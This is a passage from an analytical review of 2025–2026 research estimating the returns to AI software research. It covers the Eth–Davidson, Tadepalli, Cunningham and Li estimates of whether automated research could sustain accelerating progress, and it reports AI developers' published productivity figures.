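Eth and Davidson used the same results in 2025 and reached a best guess for r of roughly 1 to 4. For computer vision, which they considered the most relevant domain, the median estimate is 1.4, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. They checked their range against algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives r = 4. They advise treating this last estimate with particular caution.

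Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upward twice. The vision data leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, whose gains multiply with those from better training algorithms. Anthropic had informally estimated that these later improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, close to the 2.8-fold gain it cited for training algorithms. Eth and Davidson concluded that counting both kinds of improvement might double r. They thought that counting capability gains missing from efficiency data might double it again.

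Even the chess estimate would rise above 3 with both adjustments at full strength. Without them, the vision estimate is above one, but its interval extends well below one. Much of the confidence that r exceeds one therefore depends on the adjustments, which are rough. They also count additional progress without counting the effort behind it, including that of the people who work on fine-tuning and scaffolding. If the number of those people grew faster than the number of vision researchers, doubling r overcorrects.

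Eth and Davidson partly address the mismatch between training and running efficiency. In OpenAI's data on image recognition, the efficiency of running a system doubled every 15 months and the efficiency of training one doubled every 16 months. If the two improve at the same pace elsewhere, r for training is a reasonable estimate of r for running.

Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), which Tadepalli lists, put r at 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). The whole language-model range is above one, but it describes a period in which compute grew quickly alongside research staff, and the ratio can't show how much of the progress would have happened on a fixed stock of chips.

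For a range like the one for vision, Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the logarithm of r so that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09. They found a 74% chance that r is above one, but caution that this figure is a check on their calculation and doesn't validate the range.

### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli's paper of 27 October 2026 estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed one for the acceleration to last. For efficiency, he divides the growth in AI output per unit of compute, 0.92 a year, by the growth in research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 a year. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to factors of 2.5 and 2.4 a year. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

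The figure of 0.92 averages four measurements that disagree widely. The last column shows the return that each would give if used alone.

| Measurement of efficiency progress | Rate a year | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
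| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the first measures what the feedback loop depends on, but it covers a small set of openly available models over a short period, and the compute was inferred from prices. Hans Gundlach and colleagues produced the last by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run.

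If most algorithmic progress helps only in ever larger training runs, better algorithms would achieve much less on a fixed stock of chips. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies were expanding their compute, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. With fixed chips, they might have found others. The data don't show which explanation is right. Dropping the fourth measurement would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

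The estimated return depends just as much on how effort is measured. If experimental compute counts as a research input, effort grows by about 1.15 a year and the efficiency return falls to 0.80. If effort means research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grow by about 23% a year, the return rises to about 4.4. Tadepalli also notes that his two growth rates cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency figure in April 2024.

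The capability return is further from the threshold but rests on more assumptions. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. How much research a longer horizon automates depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks, which he estimates from the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's tests. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

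The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. However, the conversion depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of his inputs from their plausible ranges. The median capability return in these draws is 2.01, well below 3.45, because some of the ranges extend much further below his central values than above them. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return does in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

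Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result therefore doesn't place software on either side of the threshold, but it does show that measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Almost none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency is also the smaller of the two returns in 80% of the draws, a finding he considers more robust than either estimate.

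### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues address a different question in their paper of 15 September 2026, namely whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (rise in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1.

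They take the return to research as one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. From the relation between compute and the index, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if 4.5 more points double research effort, or about 15% per point.

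To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, according to a survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.6, well short of one.

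Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be 4% per point. Productivity gains on engineering tasks also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. Together, this evidence suggests that the strength of the loop is below 0.6.

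Two other considerations point the other way. First, the 15% threshold assumes a return to research of exactly one. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the rough estimate of 9% would exceed it. Second, 9% is an average over a period in which AI's effect was probably growing. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

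Because people still do much of the work, the feedback loop's strength could be 0.6 today and r could still be above one after full automation. Estimates of r from past progress are attempts to predict how strong the loop will be once research is fully automated.

### What the growth curve alone can show

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, an observer could infer r from the growth curve without data on effort. The current doubling time would follow a straight line over time, falling if r is above one and rising if r is below one.

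The difficulty is the size of the slope near the threshold. In the worked example, where software initially doubles every six months and λ = 1, the paths for r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 look like this:

| | r = 0.95 | r = 1 | r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in software after 1 year | 3.8 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Gain in software after 2 years | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Doubling time after 1 year | 6.4 months | 6 months | 5.6 months |
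| Doubling time after 2 years | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |

After two years the accelerating path is ahead by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who measured only the average pace would have to distinguish a doubling time of 5.6 months from one of 6.4. One of the studies that Tadepalli uses estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Uncertainty that large would hide the difference.

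Growing compute hides it too. If compute grows at a rate n, the slope of the reciprocal becomes

d(1/g)/dt = −s − λn/g.

If compute doubles every year, the second term in the worked example starts at −0.5, while s is only about 0.05 in size. The slope is −0.45 for r = 0.95 and −0.55 for r = 1.05, so the doubling time shrinks quickly in both cases. To recover the sign of s, an observer would have to estimate the contribution of compute to within 10% and subtract it. Assuming λ = 1 when the true value is 0.9 would be enough to get the sign wrong.

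Before full automation, hiring researchers and handing more tasks to AI both increase research effort, so a falling doubling time is weak evidence about r unless the observer also knows how fast effort grew.

#### How many improvements a test needs

Even with no such complications, chance limits how soon anyone could tell. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees the exact time at which every improvement arrives, knows the starting pace, and has to choose between steady growth (r = 1) and acceleration with a known exponent s. If each improvement multiplies software efficiency by 1 + h, and the observer may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case, the number of improvements needed is approximately

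n = 3.2 / (s ln(1 + h))^(2/3).

The formula is most accurate when n is large. The table applies it to the worked example, using the smooth solution to convert improvements into years.

| r | Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Time taken | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 51 | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.2 | Doubling | 14 | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.05 | 10% | 117 | 6.2 years | 15 years |
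| 1.05 | Doubling | 31 | 9.7 years | 15 years |

The observer can tell sooner with many small improvements than with a few large ones, because the average of many waiting times is less noisy. But even if r = 1.05 and each improvement is 10%, software would become about 70,000 times as efficient before the observer could be confident that growth was accelerating. By the same reasoning, distinguishing r = 0.95 from r = 1.05 would take about 19 doublings, which would last 7 years at r = 1.05 and nearly 14 at r = 0.95.

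Li and colleagues designed this test to favour the observer. Their calculations suggest that an observer who doesn't know the starting pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. If r could be any value above one, however close, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a small enough s produces data that look almost exactly like steady growth. Real observers also see papers and model releases rather than every improvement as it happens.

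### What the developers have reported

AI companies could estimate this better than outside observers, because they know how much labour and compute go into their research. These are figures the companies published in 2026, as Chan, Cunningham, Li and their colleagues report them.

| Date | Company | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Surveyed staff estimate that Claude makes them about four times as productive |
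| May | OpenAI and Google | Staff use AI in practically all parts of the company (OpenAI) and in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation (Google) |
| June | Anthropic | AI writes over 80% of approved code, and engineers each merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024 |
| July | OpenAI | The share of research compute that runs AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months |
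| September | Anthropic | The share of research and development that AI carries out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August |
| September | OpenAI | By mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday |

These figures measure how much companies use AI, how much code it writes and how productive staff feel. None is a growth rate of software efficiency, so none shows that AI has produced a sustained acceleration of research. Li and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's September report, and add that the report itself mentions that increased compute is a confounder and that human direction is still important.

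Anthropic's September figure comes closest to measuring automation. The company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli wanted to estimate the capability return from a list like this, but Anthropic published only the totals, so he used METR's tasks instead.

OpenAI's July figure shows why the usual ratio may soon stop being a good estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, partly because they have no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. If that spending is growing as fast as OpenAI's figure suggests, effort may now be growing much faster than they assume. Their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, so dividing it by a current rate of effort growth would make r look too low. Even with current figures for both, the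 ratio might not equal r, because research that is rapidly absorbing AI labour is no longer on a steady path.
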